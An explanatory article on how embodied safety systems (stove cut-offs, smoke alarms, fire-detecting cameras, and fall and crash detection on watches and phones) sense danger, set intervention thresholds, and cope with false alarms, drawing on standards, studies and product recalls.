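# How embodied AI systems detect danger to their users and intervene

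## How machines detect danger and choose a response

Some machines monitor their surroundings for danger to their users and respond when they detect it. A stove with a heat sensor above it is a simple example. If someone leaves a pan of oil unattended on a hot ring, the sensor registers the rising temperature and a processor compares the reading with a stored limit. The unit beeps if the reading exceeds the limit, and cuts the power if nobody presses its button within half a minute. It can also beep at a cook who is searing a steak and knows how hot the pan is, and it may stay silent while a tea towel begins to smoulder at the edge of the stove.

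Smoke alarms, watches that call for help, cars that brake by themselves and industrial robots that stop when a person approaches all work in similar ways. Engineers use the term "embodied AI" for software that interprets sensor data and acts through a physical body, such as a car or a robot. Older systems mostly follow fixed rules, while the newest use AI models trained on data. In both cases, someone has to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before the machine responds, and how far the response may go against the wishes of the person it protects.

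### Hazards and the order of preference

The basic vocabulary comes from factory machinery. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine designers, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The hot ring is a hazard for as long as it stays hot. A hazardous situation exposes a person to at least one hazard, as when a child reaches across the ring. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. These distinctions matter for sensing because a device that detects only the hazard will often respond when nobody is near enough to get hurt.

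The standard covers only machinery, meaning assemblies with at least one moving part, so it excludes smoke alarms. But OPSS, the UK's product-safety regulator, uses the same wording to define hazard in its lexicon of risk terms, and applies the definition to products, substances and premises.

ISO also ranks the remedies. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the standard's second edition, sets out a three-step method that designers must follow in sequence:

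1. Inherently safe design eliminates the hazard or reduces the risk at its source. A ring that cannot get hot enough to ignite oil needs no fire sensor.
2. Safeguarding covers what design cannot remove. It includes physical guards, and protective devices such as sensors that stop a machine when someone enters a danger zone.
3. Information for use deals with whatever risk remains. The term takes in manuals and signs, and also flashing lights and sirens.

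The steps are ranked this way because features built into a machine are likely to keep working, whereas safeguards can fail, people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. By this logic, almost everything a machine does on detecting danger is second or third best. An automatic stop belongs to step two and a warning to step three, so a cooler ring is preferable to a cleverer sensor. The 2010 edition still applies, but a third draft of its successor, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), went out for comment in the UK on 20 July 2026.

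### From sensor to response

Where the hazard has to stay, protection runs through a chain of sensing, estimating, deciding, acting and handing back.

No sensor measures danger directly. A heat sensor measures temperature, a watch measures acceleration, and a camera records light. Systems infer danger from these measurements, and errors occur when the measurements don't match the actual danger. For example, searing a steak can set off a heat alarm. Engineers call this a nuisance alarm, a false alarm with a real but harmless cause. More accurate electronics would not prevent it, since the sensor measured the heat correctly.

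Estimating turns the sensor reading into a judgement of how likely the danger is. In a simple heat alarm, this judgement is implicit in the temperature limit the designer chose. In a newer system, an AI model may produce a score for each moment. The score can be treated as a probability only if it matches how often danger actually occurs. For example, about 5% of the moments that score 5% should turn out to be dangerous.

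The machine warns or acts when its estimate of the probability of danger exceeds a threshold. The total time from the event to the machine's response must be shorter than the time before harm occurs, so ISO asks designers to consider whether a hazardous situation leads to harm slowly, quickly or suddenly. Oil heating on a stove allows minutes for a response, while a robot arm may allow only a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore use the arm's response delay to calculate a minimum distance between it and people.

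The action should also leave the machine in a safe state, a condition that limits harm. For a stove, this is "off", but a machine holding a heavy load must not drop it when the power fails. ISO requires an emergency stop to halt the process as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards, and suggests that an emergency stop may be the wrong solution where this is impossible. Loss of information can also trigger a stop. For example, a machine under wireless control must halt when it no longer receives the correct signals.

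Returning control to the user is the easiest stage to forget. Under the draft, an emergency stop holds until someone resets it at the place where the command was given. The reset must only permit a restart, not cause one, because a person may still be inside the danger zone. A stove unit that followed this principle would keep the ring off until somebody deliberately turned it on again.

The action itself can be anything from a light to a takeover. The stove again gives an example of each.

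| Response | On the stove | Cost when it is needless |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A light shows that the ring is hot | Almost nothing |
| Warn | The unit beeps | Brief annoyance, and less attention next time |
| Ask | A voice asks whether anyone is cooking | An interruption |
| Call a third party | A message goes to a relative or the fire service | Someone else's time, and some privacy |
| Slow or stop | The unit lowers the heat or cuts the power | A spoiled meal |
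| Refuse | The ring will not switch on | The person cannot cook |
| Take control | A robot lifts the pan off the ring | Possibly a new injury, from spilled oil |

The table lists responses roughly from mild to intrusive, though a needless call to the fire service can have far worse consequences than a needless power cut. Informing and warning leave the decision with the person, so they achieve nothing if the person is asleep or out of earshot. Responses lower in the table work without anyone's help, so a system can overreach by intervening needlessly, more forcefully than the danger warrants, or against a choice that is the user's to make. Refusal is especially contentious when the person giving the command is also the one at risk.

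One partial remedy is an override, which lets the person cancel or overpower the intervention. Another is a warning. ISO recommends that one precede or accompany any automatic measure that takes a machine out of its operator's control, so that the operator can still act. The warning has to come before the hazardous event, and people have to be able to recognise it and distinguish it from every other signal. The draft also cautions designers about "sensorial saturation", where so many lights and sounds compete that people disable the warning devices.

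### When acting is worth it

A yes-or-no detector has four possible outcomes. When the danger is real, the machine either responds (a hit) or does not (a miss). When there is no danger, it either responds anyway (a false alarm) or stays silent. With a given sensor, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. For example, a lower temperature limit on the stove catches more fires but also interrupts normal cooking more often, such as when someone is searing a steak.

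According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, almost all safety-related workplaces follow a "fail-safe approach", with alarm thresholds set very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false. Whether such low thresholds are a mistake depends on how much harm a missed event does compared with a false alarm.

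Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. The expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so the machine should act when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives p × B > C − p × C. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, and the threshold is therefore

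p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose that cutting the power would prevent burns that amount to 1,000 units of harm, and that spoiling dinner does 10 units of harm. The device should then cut the power whenever the probability of danger exceeds p* = 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. It should therefore act even when there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

The rule has a long history in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person, and this is equivalent to the formula above. B is easy to get wrong because it is the difference between two outcomes for a sick person, with and without treatment. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, the harm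 is 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, 5 for a needless intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / 85, or about 6%.

Each response has its own B and C, and so its own threshold. If a needless beep does 1 unit of harm, and half the time nobody is near enough to hear it, B falls to 500 and the threshold for beeping is about 0.2%. If lifting the pan needlessly risks 200 units of harm, the threshold for lifting it is about 17%. This difference in thresholds is why some machines begin with a warning and then escalate.

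A machine can also question the user before deciding whether to intervene. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, expressed as probabilities of disease, for a doctor who can order a test. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests first. For a machine, asking "Are you all right?" is often the easiest test, provided there is time to wait for the reply.

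Two of the formula's inputs, B and C, are easy to get wrong. B has to allow for interventions that fail. If cutting the power prevents the burn only half the time, the stove's threshold doubles to about 2%. C depends on whose values are used. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, and the threshold rises in proportion to it. A manufacturer that sets a single C for millions of households will set it too low for the people who most dislike interference, and they will see the machine's interventions as overreach.

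Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. The classic formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. That assumption fails when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent. In the stove example, if p already means the chance that someone gets burned, then B must be the full harm of a burn. Discounting B again for the chance that a fire injures nobody would make the unit too slow to act.

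### Why most alarms can be false

The estimate p depends heavily on the base rate, which is the fraction of the occasions the machine judges in which the danger occurs. Serious dangers at home are rare, which makes any given alarm much less likely to signal a real one.

When a danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the device is accurate. For example, a device might detect 99% of real dangers and give a false alarm on only 0.1% of safe days. If the danger arises once in 100,000 device-days, the device will almost certainly catch it, but will also give about 100 false alarms, because 0.1% of the other 99,999 days is about 100. This means only about one alarm in 100 is real.

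Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% leaves the share of alarms that are real at about one in 100. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.01% of days, raises that share to about one in 11. The largest gain comes from giving the device to people who face the danger more often. If the danger arises once in 1,000 days, about half of the original device's alarms are real.

The same figures also look very different to a household and to a monitoring company. A household would have a false alarm about once every three years, and might reasonably think the device excellent. A company monitoring a million of these devices would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day, along with 10 real ones.

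Whether a system should act on an alarm that is right 1% of the time depends on the threshold. With the stove's values, acting on every alarm over 100,000 days would prevent about 990 units of harm and cause about 1,000, which is roughly break-even. Asking the user first makes the remaining alarms more reliable. Suppose that people cancel nine in ten false alarms and that nine in ten real emergencies go unanswered. About 10 false alarms then remain for every 0.9 real ones, so roughly one unanswered alarm in 12 is real, well above the 1% threshold. However, asking delays the response, and people will occasionally cancel an alarm that was right.

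### How people respond to unreliable warnings

A formula that treats each alarm separately leaves out how repeated false alarms affect the person who hears them. Researchers divide that person's response into compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, uses compliance to mean the tendency to act when an alert sounds and reliance to mean the tendency not to act while none sounds. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these definitions over "trust" because both describe behaviour that an observer can measure.

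Ideally, compliance would depend on the share of alarms that are real, and reliance on the share of silences that are safe. About 99 in 100 of the alarms from the device above are false, but a danger goes undetected on only about one in ten million of its silent days. A well-informed user would therefore doubt nearly every alarm but almost always trust the device when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses reduced only people's reliance on a warning system, meaning their willingness to trust it when it was quiet. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, meaning their willingness to act on an alarm. If this holds outside the laboratory, a low alarm threshold, which produces more false alarms, does more harm than the annoyance of each needless alarm would suggest.

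Studies of drivers agree that false alarms worsen responses to warnings, but differ on how much. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback* links false alarms to slower reactions and fewer responses, known as the "cry wolf" effect. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Those whose first two alerts had been true moved over more quickly at the third event than those who had already received a false one. The number of false alerts, one or two, made no difference.

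In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, one experiment used warnings that sometimes missed a hazard, and a second added false alarms. In the second, participants ignored the warnings whether or not the system was highly reliable, although some earlier work had found that behaviour varied with reliability. Other simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed something critical.

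It is harder to notice when users put too much trust in a system's silence, because nothing happens until a danger is missed. The clearest evidence comes from people searching medical images for tumours with software that marks suspicious areas. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed far fewer tumours inside the marked area, but relied too heavily on the marks. Wrong marks also led them to report more tumours that were not there. Participants missed 21% of tumours with one method of presenting the marks and 32% with another, with no difference in false alarms.

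These experiments pack many events into a short session, whereas a home device may give one false alarm in three years. They are good evidence for the direction of the effects but a poor guide to how many false alarms a household will tolerate. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* calls for research in more natural settings.

The main consequence for the threshold is that B is not fixed. If half the users learn from false alarms to ignore a beep, the beep prevents half as much harm. An automatic power cut does not depend on compliance, but an irritated owner can unplug the unit, after which it prevents nothing. ISO tells designers to expect this, and it lists incentives for defeating a safety measure that would be familiar at home: the measure slows the user down, is hard to use, or prevents a task altogether.

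### How reliably the machine itself must work

All of this assumes that the device is in working order. ISO calls a function a safety function if its failure can immediately increase the risk. Examples include stopping a hazardous process, preventing its restart and triggering an alarm. A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, grades how reliably a control system performs such a function, from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). According to IFA (2017), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, the level a function needs depends on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still avoid the accident. *PL (Performance Level)*, by the sensor manufacturer Keyence, lists the range of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour for each level. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure in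 10,000 hours, level d fewer than one in a million, and level e fewer than one in 10 million, or about 1,100 years of continuous operation. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same five levels to the 2023 edition of the standard. These figures count only failures of the control system. If a stove unit correctly measures the heat of a steak and cuts the power, that is a false alarm, but the control system has not failed. The draft of ISO 12100 goes somewhat further for machines that learn. It lists AI that changes in unintended ways among the causes of hazardous behaviour, for example when its rate of misses or false alarms comes to exceed an acceptable limit.

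## Smoke alarms that must tell a fire from cooking

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission sent interviewers into 1,060 homes for its *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) and found that about 99% of US households have a smoke alarm. In the year before the visit, 42% of households with an alarm had heard it go off when there was no fire, and 77% of those blamed cooking. Only 3% had had an accidental fire.

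### What the sensors measure

An ionization alarm contains a speck of radioactive material that charges the air between two metal plates, so a small current flows. Smoke particles capture some of the charge, and the alarm sounds when the current drops far enough. A photoelectric alarm shines a light across a dark chamber that has a light sensor outside the beam. In clean air almost no light reaches the sensor, but smoke scatters some onto it.

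Ionization sensors respond best to the many tiny particles of a flaming fire, such as burning paper. Photoelectric sensors respond best to the larger particles of a smouldering fire, such as one started by a cigarette in a sofa. Some alarms contain both, and the manufacturer must choose how to combine their readings. An alarm that sounds when either reading is high will detect more fires than one that requires both to be high, but it will also give more false alarms from cooking, such as making toast.

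A carbon monoxide sensor detects incomplete burning, which helps an alarm tell a fire from cooking because a smouldering sofa gives off far more of the gas than a normal frying pan does. It also detects fumes from a faulty boiler. People cannot smell carbon monoxide, although 12% of the households in the CPSC survey thought they could. Heat sensors respond only when the air reaches a set temperature or warms unusually fast. Cooking rarely sets them off, but a room can fill with smoke before the ceiling gets hot.

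Cooking is hard to rule out because it produces real smoke. Hot fat gives off fine droplets, charring bread gives off smoke, and the sensor responds to particles from any source. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024), a study by the US standards institute NIST, cites average particle diameters from 0.41 micrometres for grilled hamburgers to 0.77 for dark toast, and fires produce particles of these sizes too.

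### Missing, disconnected and silent alarms

The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) analysed more than 1.7 million home fires from 2012 to 2016. According to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*, 40% of the fatal fires happened where there was no alarm, and another 17% where the alarm failed to operate. Of the alarms that failed, 43% had missing or disconnected batteries. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* found that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery alarms.

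According to a 2015 NFPA fact sheet, nuisance alarms (those that sound needlessly) are the leading reason people disconnect smoke alarms. It is hard to establish how many people do this. In a 2024 survey by the manufacturer First Alert, 41% of respondents said they had disconnected an alarm after a nuisance alarm, and 35% said they had taken out the batteries, but the company was promoting a model that it says reduces nuisance alarms.

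CPSC's interviewers heard of far fewer disabled alarms. About 2% of households said they had deliberately disabled one (27% of the 8% that believed some of their smoke alarms were not working). Of the 12 households that had disconnected an alarm, four called it a nuisance and five said it no longer worked. These numbers are small, and people may not admit to a visitor that they disabled a safety device, so the true rate could be well above 2%. The interviewers' own tests, which are more reliable, showed that 16% of households had no working alarm of any kind, nearly always because the alarms they owned did not work.

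A working alarm can also stay silent during a fire. In the same survey, 39 households reported having had a fire, and the smoke alarm alerted 21 of them. Most of the households that heard nothing said too little smoke had reached the alarm, but five thought enough had.

Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) reports an NFPA estimate that working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%. Such comparisons can be biased because homes without alarms differ in other ways. In an extreme example from Lithuania, an official says in Daily Baltic's *Fire officials say 98% of this year's victims lacked smoke alarms* (2026) that 98% of the 65 people killed by fires so far that year had no alarm, while about 60% of the population has one. Taken at face value, these figures would make people without an alarm about 70 times as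 likely to die in a fire, whereas the American estimate implies two and a half times. Alarms alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. People without them may also be more likely to smoke carelessly or neglect a stove, the two most common causes of fire in Lithuania.

### The hamburger test

UL, an American safety-testing organisation, publishes UL 217, the US standard for smoke alarms. For decades, the standard's test fires burned materials that are no longer the main ones in homes. Roberts (2018) explains in *New Tests for Smoke Alarms and Detectors* that furnishings were once mostly made of natural materials such as cotton, and that the new tests target synthetic ones. The main concern was polyurethane foam, a common filling for sofas and mattresses. UL's *Smoke Alarm Fire Testing Research* found that smoke from this foam differs from the smoke in the tests then in use.

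In 2015 UL therefore added two foam fires to the standard, one flaming and one smouldering. Making alarms more sensitive to foam fires could also have made them more sensitive to cooking smoke, so UL added a cooking test. In that test, according to slides by the manufacturer Honeywell, two frozen hamburgers cook under an electric grill. Another manufacturer, Gentex (2019), says hamburgers suit the test because they produce small particles first and larger ones later, which challenges every type of sensor, and because the results are repeatable.

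The alarm hangs 10 feet (3 metres) from the cooker. It must stay silent while smoke from cooking hamburgers blocks no more than 1.5% of a beam of light per foot, and must then respond to a flaming foam fire. In the draft that CPSC (2015) commented on, the alarm had to respond before the foam smoke reached 5% per foot. Roberts expected the tests to become compulsory in May 2020, but manufacturers had until June 2024.

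Mensch and colleagues built a mock kitchen to find out whether one food can represent all cooking. They ran 120 tests covering ten cooking scenarios, from making toast to stir-frying vegetables, with the extractor hood on in half the tests. Four of the alarm models they tested had passed the new standard, and six were older designs. The table shows the share of tests in which an alarm sounded during cooking or in the two minutes afterwards.

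| Alarm type | All foods, hood off | All foods, hood on | Grilled hamburgers, hood off | Fried bacon, hood off | Dark toast, hood off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 31% | 8% | 46% | 83% | 50% |
| Older ionization | 43% | 9% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Older photoelectric | 12% | 8% | 17% | 75% | 0% |
| Older dual-sensor | 21% | 12% | 50% | 67% | 58% |

As a group, the new alarms were not clearly better than the old ones. With the hood off, the best new alarm sounded in 17% of tests and the worst in 52%. Turning on the hood made more difference than replacing an old alarm with a new one.

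The new models sounded in nearly half the hamburger tests, even though they had passed a hamburger test required for sale. This was partly because the mock kitchen was much smaller than UL's test room and the alarms hung less than 2 metres from the front of the cooker. UL 217 also permits an alarm to sound as soon as the smoke exceeds 1.5% per foot, a level that ordinary cooking in a small room may well exceed.

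The older photoelectric models performed best in these tests, which covered only cooking. An earlier NIST study concluded that probably no older model would pass all the new tests, including the foam fires. Mensch and colleagues see the hamburger test as a baseline that keeps alarms from becoming too sensitive as they get better at detecting foam fires. That aim is more modest than ending nuisance alarms, and their results are consistent with it.

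Many homes resemble the mock kitchen more than UL's test room. In the CPSC survey, 53% of the alarms nearest the kitchen were within 10 feet of the stove, closer than recommended. In kitchen-fire tests published by CPSC, alarms farther from the stove usually went off needlessly less often, but the farthest ones could leave people less than two minutes to escape. Alarms that meet the new standard will also take years to reach most homes. NFPA advises replacing alarms after ten years, and only 13% of surveyed households knew that.

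### Nest Protect and the wave

Nest Labs tried to reduce the annoyance of alarms set off by cooking without making the sensor less sensitive. Its Nest Protect, launched in 2013, was an internet-connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that could speak. While smoke was still below the level for a full alarm, it gave a spoken early warning, which Nest called a "Heads-Up", so that a cook could open a window before the siren started.

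According to the recall notice in Justia's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke + CO Alarms*, a cook could also temporarily silence some Nest Protect alerts by waving an arm vigorously near the unit, and this feature was on by default. It helped people who could not reach an alarm on the ceiling. Waving is also far safer than removing the battery, because the silence is temporary.

People also move their arms when they are trying to escape from a fire or put one out, and the alarm could mistake this movement for a wave. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) describes the hazard as activity near the device that could prevent the alarm from sounding immediately. An override meant for false alarms could therefore delay a real one, and the movement that triggered it was probably more likely in an emergency than during smoky cooking.

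Nest stopped selling the alarm in April 2014 after recognising the problem, and recalled about 440,000 units on 21 May. ABC7 Chicago's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014) reports that the company had received no reports of related incidents, injuries or property damage, and that it offered an electronic update to disable the wave. The update removed this override but did not change the sensors. CPSC also listed a refund, which mattered because an offline alarm cannot receive an update.

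Google retired the product a decade later, in March 2025, as Android Authority's *Google retires two smart home products and co-launches two replacements* (2025) reports, and recommended a First Alert model in its place. First Alert's *Connected Home Compatibility* advertises voice alerts with "Heads-up Warnings" on the replacement, so early warnings are still available.

### Cameras that look for fire

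A camera can use information that a particle sensor lacks, such as the shape of a flame or where the smoke comes from. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested two small AI models that can run on cheap hardware, using 4,306 images with and without fire or smoke. Each model gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. At the same alarm threshold of 0.5, one model missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%.

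Sandireddy addresses this by setting the threshold from examples. For a target of 5% misses, one collects images of real fires and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them fall below. Both models then met the target, with false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the harmless images. Lowering misses to 1% raised false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9%, because the models had given some real fires a score of almost zero.

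Even a 1.2% false-alarm rate would produce about 17 false alarms a day from a camera that judged one image a minute, if the errors were random. They would not be, since a camera that mistakes a lamp for a flame will keep doing so, and a real system could also compare successive frames. The dataset also deliberately includes many harmless scenes that resemble fire. The highest-scoring false alarms included fog, clouds and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. The models were weakest on images with smoke but no flames, detecting about 92% of them, and faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. These results don't show how well a camera would tell frying from a fire in a kitchen.

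### When cutting the heat is better

A stove that limits its own temperature avoids much of the problem of recognising smoke. Newer American electric-coil cookers must pass a test for the ignition of cooking oil, and the one in Mensch and colleagues' kitchen did so with a temperature sensor that switched the burner off and on. The burner cut out before some foods were well done, so the researchers did most of their frying on a separate burner without the limiter. Limiting the heat can prevent ignition without preventing smoke, and bacon fried on the limited burner still set off most of the alarms.

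Evidence from homes is only starting to arrive. FireRescue1's *Mich. FD launches SmartBurner pilot to prevent cooking fires* (2026) describes a federally funded pilot in Sterling Heights, Michigan, one of three sites in the country. The city was fitting temperature-limiting burners in an apartment complex in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the burners prevent fires or whether residents tolerate them.

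The choice between cutting the heat and sounding an alarm depends largely on whether anyone is in a position to respond. Let p be the probability that a fire will start if nobody acts, and B the harm it would do. Let s be the chance that a cut-off prevents the fire, and q the chance that somebody hears the alarm and reaches the stove in time. Cutting the heat is then the better choice when

p × B × (s − q) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless cut − cost of a needless alarm)

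As before, B for the stove is 1,000 units of harm, a needless cut-off does 10 units and a needless alarm does 1. If the cut-off works nine times in ten (s = 0.9) and somebody responds to the alarm half the time (q = 0.5), the cut-off is better once p exceeds 9 / 409, or about 2%. If the cook is standing at the stove, q is about as high as s, and the cut-off has no advantage over the alarm. But if needless alarms lead people to take out the battery, they may do more harm than a spoiled meal. The cut-off is then better at any p, provided that it works at least as often as somebody responds to the alarm.

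When NIST heated oil and bacon until they caught fire, smoke typically reached alarm level at least two minutes before ignition. In that time, it also became thicker than the smoke from hamburgers fried while someone attended the pan. A cut-off for unattended pans could therefore use a higher smoke threshold than an alarm, interrupt fewer meals and still act before a fire starts.

Once a pan catches fire, switching off the burner may not stop the fire. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robots and connected sensors, models a pan that keeps burning after the burner is off. At that point people need an alarm to warn them to leave, as they do when a fire starts away from the stove.

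## Watches and phones that call for help after a fall or crash

Some watches and phones call for help when they detect a hard fall or a car crash and the owner does not respond. Unlike a smoke alarm, they can help someone who lives alone and is lying unconscious on the floor. Richtel reported in the New York Times that Apple introduced fall detection on its watches in 2018 and crash detection on its watches and phones in September 2022.

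### How the sensors recognise a fall or a crash

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. Most fall detectors combine the three readings into a single magnitude:

a = √(x² + y² + z²)

The total acceleration measured by a watch's or phone's accelerometer is 1 g, the pull of gravity, when the device is at rest. It drops below 1 g as a person falls, then jumps when they hit the floor. Afterwards it settles near 1 g again, but gravity now acts along a different axis of the device because the person is lying down.

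Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, describe 13 algorithms that look for parts of this pattern. One of the more elaborate, for a sensor worn at the waist, requires all of the following:

- The reading drops below 0.65 g and exceeds 2.8 g within 0.6 seconds.
- The downward speed passes 0.7 metres per second.
- Between one and three seconds later, the body is tilted by more than 60 degrees for most of the time.

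Requiring both a hard impact and a horizontal position afterward rules out jumping, which leaves the person upright, and going to bed, which involves no impact. Falls are harder to detect with a watch than with a waist sensor because the wrist moves independently of the rest of the body. Apple's algorithm uses the path of the wrist along with the acceleration at impact.

Crash detection uses more sensors than fall detection. The Colorado Sun lists an accelerometer, a gyroscope (which measures rotation), GPS, a barometer and a microphone. GPS can show whether the device was moving at the speed of a car before it stopped. The Durango Herald explains that the barometer detects the change in air pressure when an airbag inflates. The microphone picks up the noise of the collision. Apple developed its crash detection with data from crash laboratories, real crashes and a lot of ordinary driving.

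### From the first tap to the call

Apple gives this sequence for a watch that detects a hard fall:

1. The watch taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays a message. The wearer can call the emergency services or press "I'm OK".
2. If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for an answer and does not call automatically.
3. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, a 30-second countdown begins, with more taps and an alarm that gets louder. The wearer can still cancel.
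4. The watch calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message, which reports a hard fall and gives the location as coordinates. The message then gets quieter so that the wearer or a bystander can talk.
5. The watch sends the location to the wearer's emergency contacts.

An automatic call therefore goes out about a minute and a half after the fall at the earliest. The crash sequence is faster, with 10 seconds for the first alert and 30 for a second countdown, during which the phone makes a whooping sound, vibrates and flashes its lights. Apple describes no check for movement after a crash, so an uninjured person who is moving but misses both alerts will trigger a call.

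Crash detection is on by default for everyone, but fall detection turns on automatically only for people aged 55 and over. They fall more often, so each alert is more likely to be real. Owners can turn off either feature. Both need a connection to call for help, though newer devices can use a satellite if no other connection is available.

### Why silence counts as evidence of injury

An uninjured person can cancel the countdown with one tap, so the device treats a lack of response as a sign that the person cannot respond.

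There is good reason to act on that sign when the user is older. Bagalà and colleagues cite estimates that up to 47% of uninjured fallers cannot get up without help, and that half of the older people who lie on the floor for hours after a fall die within six months. The time on the floor probably doesn't cause all of those deaths, since frail people are more likely both to get stuck and to die soon anyway. But it can cause dehydration, pneumonia and muscle damage. Some people also don't press an emergency button even when they can, which is a reason to make the call automatic. A 90-second wait does very little harm compared with hours on the floor.

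How strong the evidence is depends on how often uninjured people fail to respond:

odds of injury after silence = odds before × P(silence if injured) / P(silence if uninjured)

In the first section's example, users didn't respond in nine in ten real emergencies but only one in ten false alarms, so silence multiplied the odds of a real emergency by nine. If nine in ten uninjured people also fail to respond, silence doesn't change the odds.

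In Clarke's *An alarming number of 911 calls*, the sheriff's office in Boise County, Idaho, says that many people in winter clothing don't notice their watch's alarm or can't switch it off in time to stop the call. A jacket and fleece cover the watch, and a helmet covers the ears. Eye on Sun Valley describes a skier who was concentrating so hard that she didn't hear the alarm. Dispatchers tried to call and text her, and were planning a rescue by the time her family got through to her.

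The watch can also fail to call for someone who needs help. A person with a head injury may be moving about but too confused to answer, and under Apple's rules for falls, the watch would keep waiting for a response.

### Staged falls and real ones

Researchers have mostly tested fall detectors on volunteers who fall on purpose. The elaborate algorithm described above detected every staged fall in its developers' own test. Bagalà and colleagues instead ran their 13 algorithms on 29 real falls, recorded with a sensor on the lower back. Most came from people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease resembling Parkinson's that causes frequent falls. On average the algorithms detected 57% of the falls, and the best detected 83%. Over a day's recording from three of the patients, the algorithms gave between 3 and 85 false alarms.

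The sample is small and the disease unusual. The detection rates may also be slightly too low, because the researchers had to leave out three falls that exceeded the sensor's range, and hard impacts should be easy to detect. Even so, the gap is too large for these limitations to explain.

Staged falls differ from real ones because volunteers know they are about to fall, land on mats, and are usually young and healthy. In the 29 real falls, some people hit a wall or a locker on the way down, and others landed on a bed or sofa. One earlier algorithm, developed on young volunteers, had an impact threshold of 3.52 g, but the weakest impact in the real falls was 1.79 g, about half of that. A threshold low enough to detect that fall would also pick up many more harmless movements.

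False alarms are also harder to measure with volunteers, because a short list of scripted activities leaves out most of what people do in a day. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports no false alarms among five young adults, but ten in 214 hours among nine care-home residents, or about one every 21 hours. The system detected the only fall that occurred, but one fall is too few to estimate its detection rate.

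Training on real falls reduces missed falls more than it reduces false alarms. The best method in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* detected over 80% of real falls but gave a false alarm about every two hours. Real falls are rare. Bagalà and colleagues estimate that recording 100 of them takes about 100,000 days of monitoring. At that rate, even three false alarms a day would mean 3,000 for every fall. No emergency service could accept such a device without a further check like the minute of stillness or the countdown.

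None of these studies tested Apple's detector, so they do not give its error rate, but they do give a reason to distrust accuracy figures based on staged falls, which are still common. *Fall detection using accelerometer-based smartphones* (Stampfler, Elgendi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 phone-based systems and found that only young people had performed the recorded falls. A 2026 review, *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, includes a prototype with 100% accuracy, based on 35 simulated falls among seven participants. Current devices also do not accurately detect falls from wheelchairs, although falls affect about 60% of older wheelchair users, according to *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025).

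### False calls from ski slopes and roller coasters

The first complaints about crash detection came within weeks of its launch. Between 18 September and 9 October 2022, an emergency centre in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls from the iPhones of people riding a roller coaster, according to a news report by *WCPO* (2022).

When the ski season started, the devices gave nuisance alarms, like those cooking smoke causes in a smoke detector. A rescuer quoted in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) thought the devices misclassified a chairlift as a car and a sudden stop at the bottom of the slope as a crash. Other alarms went off when skiers fell.

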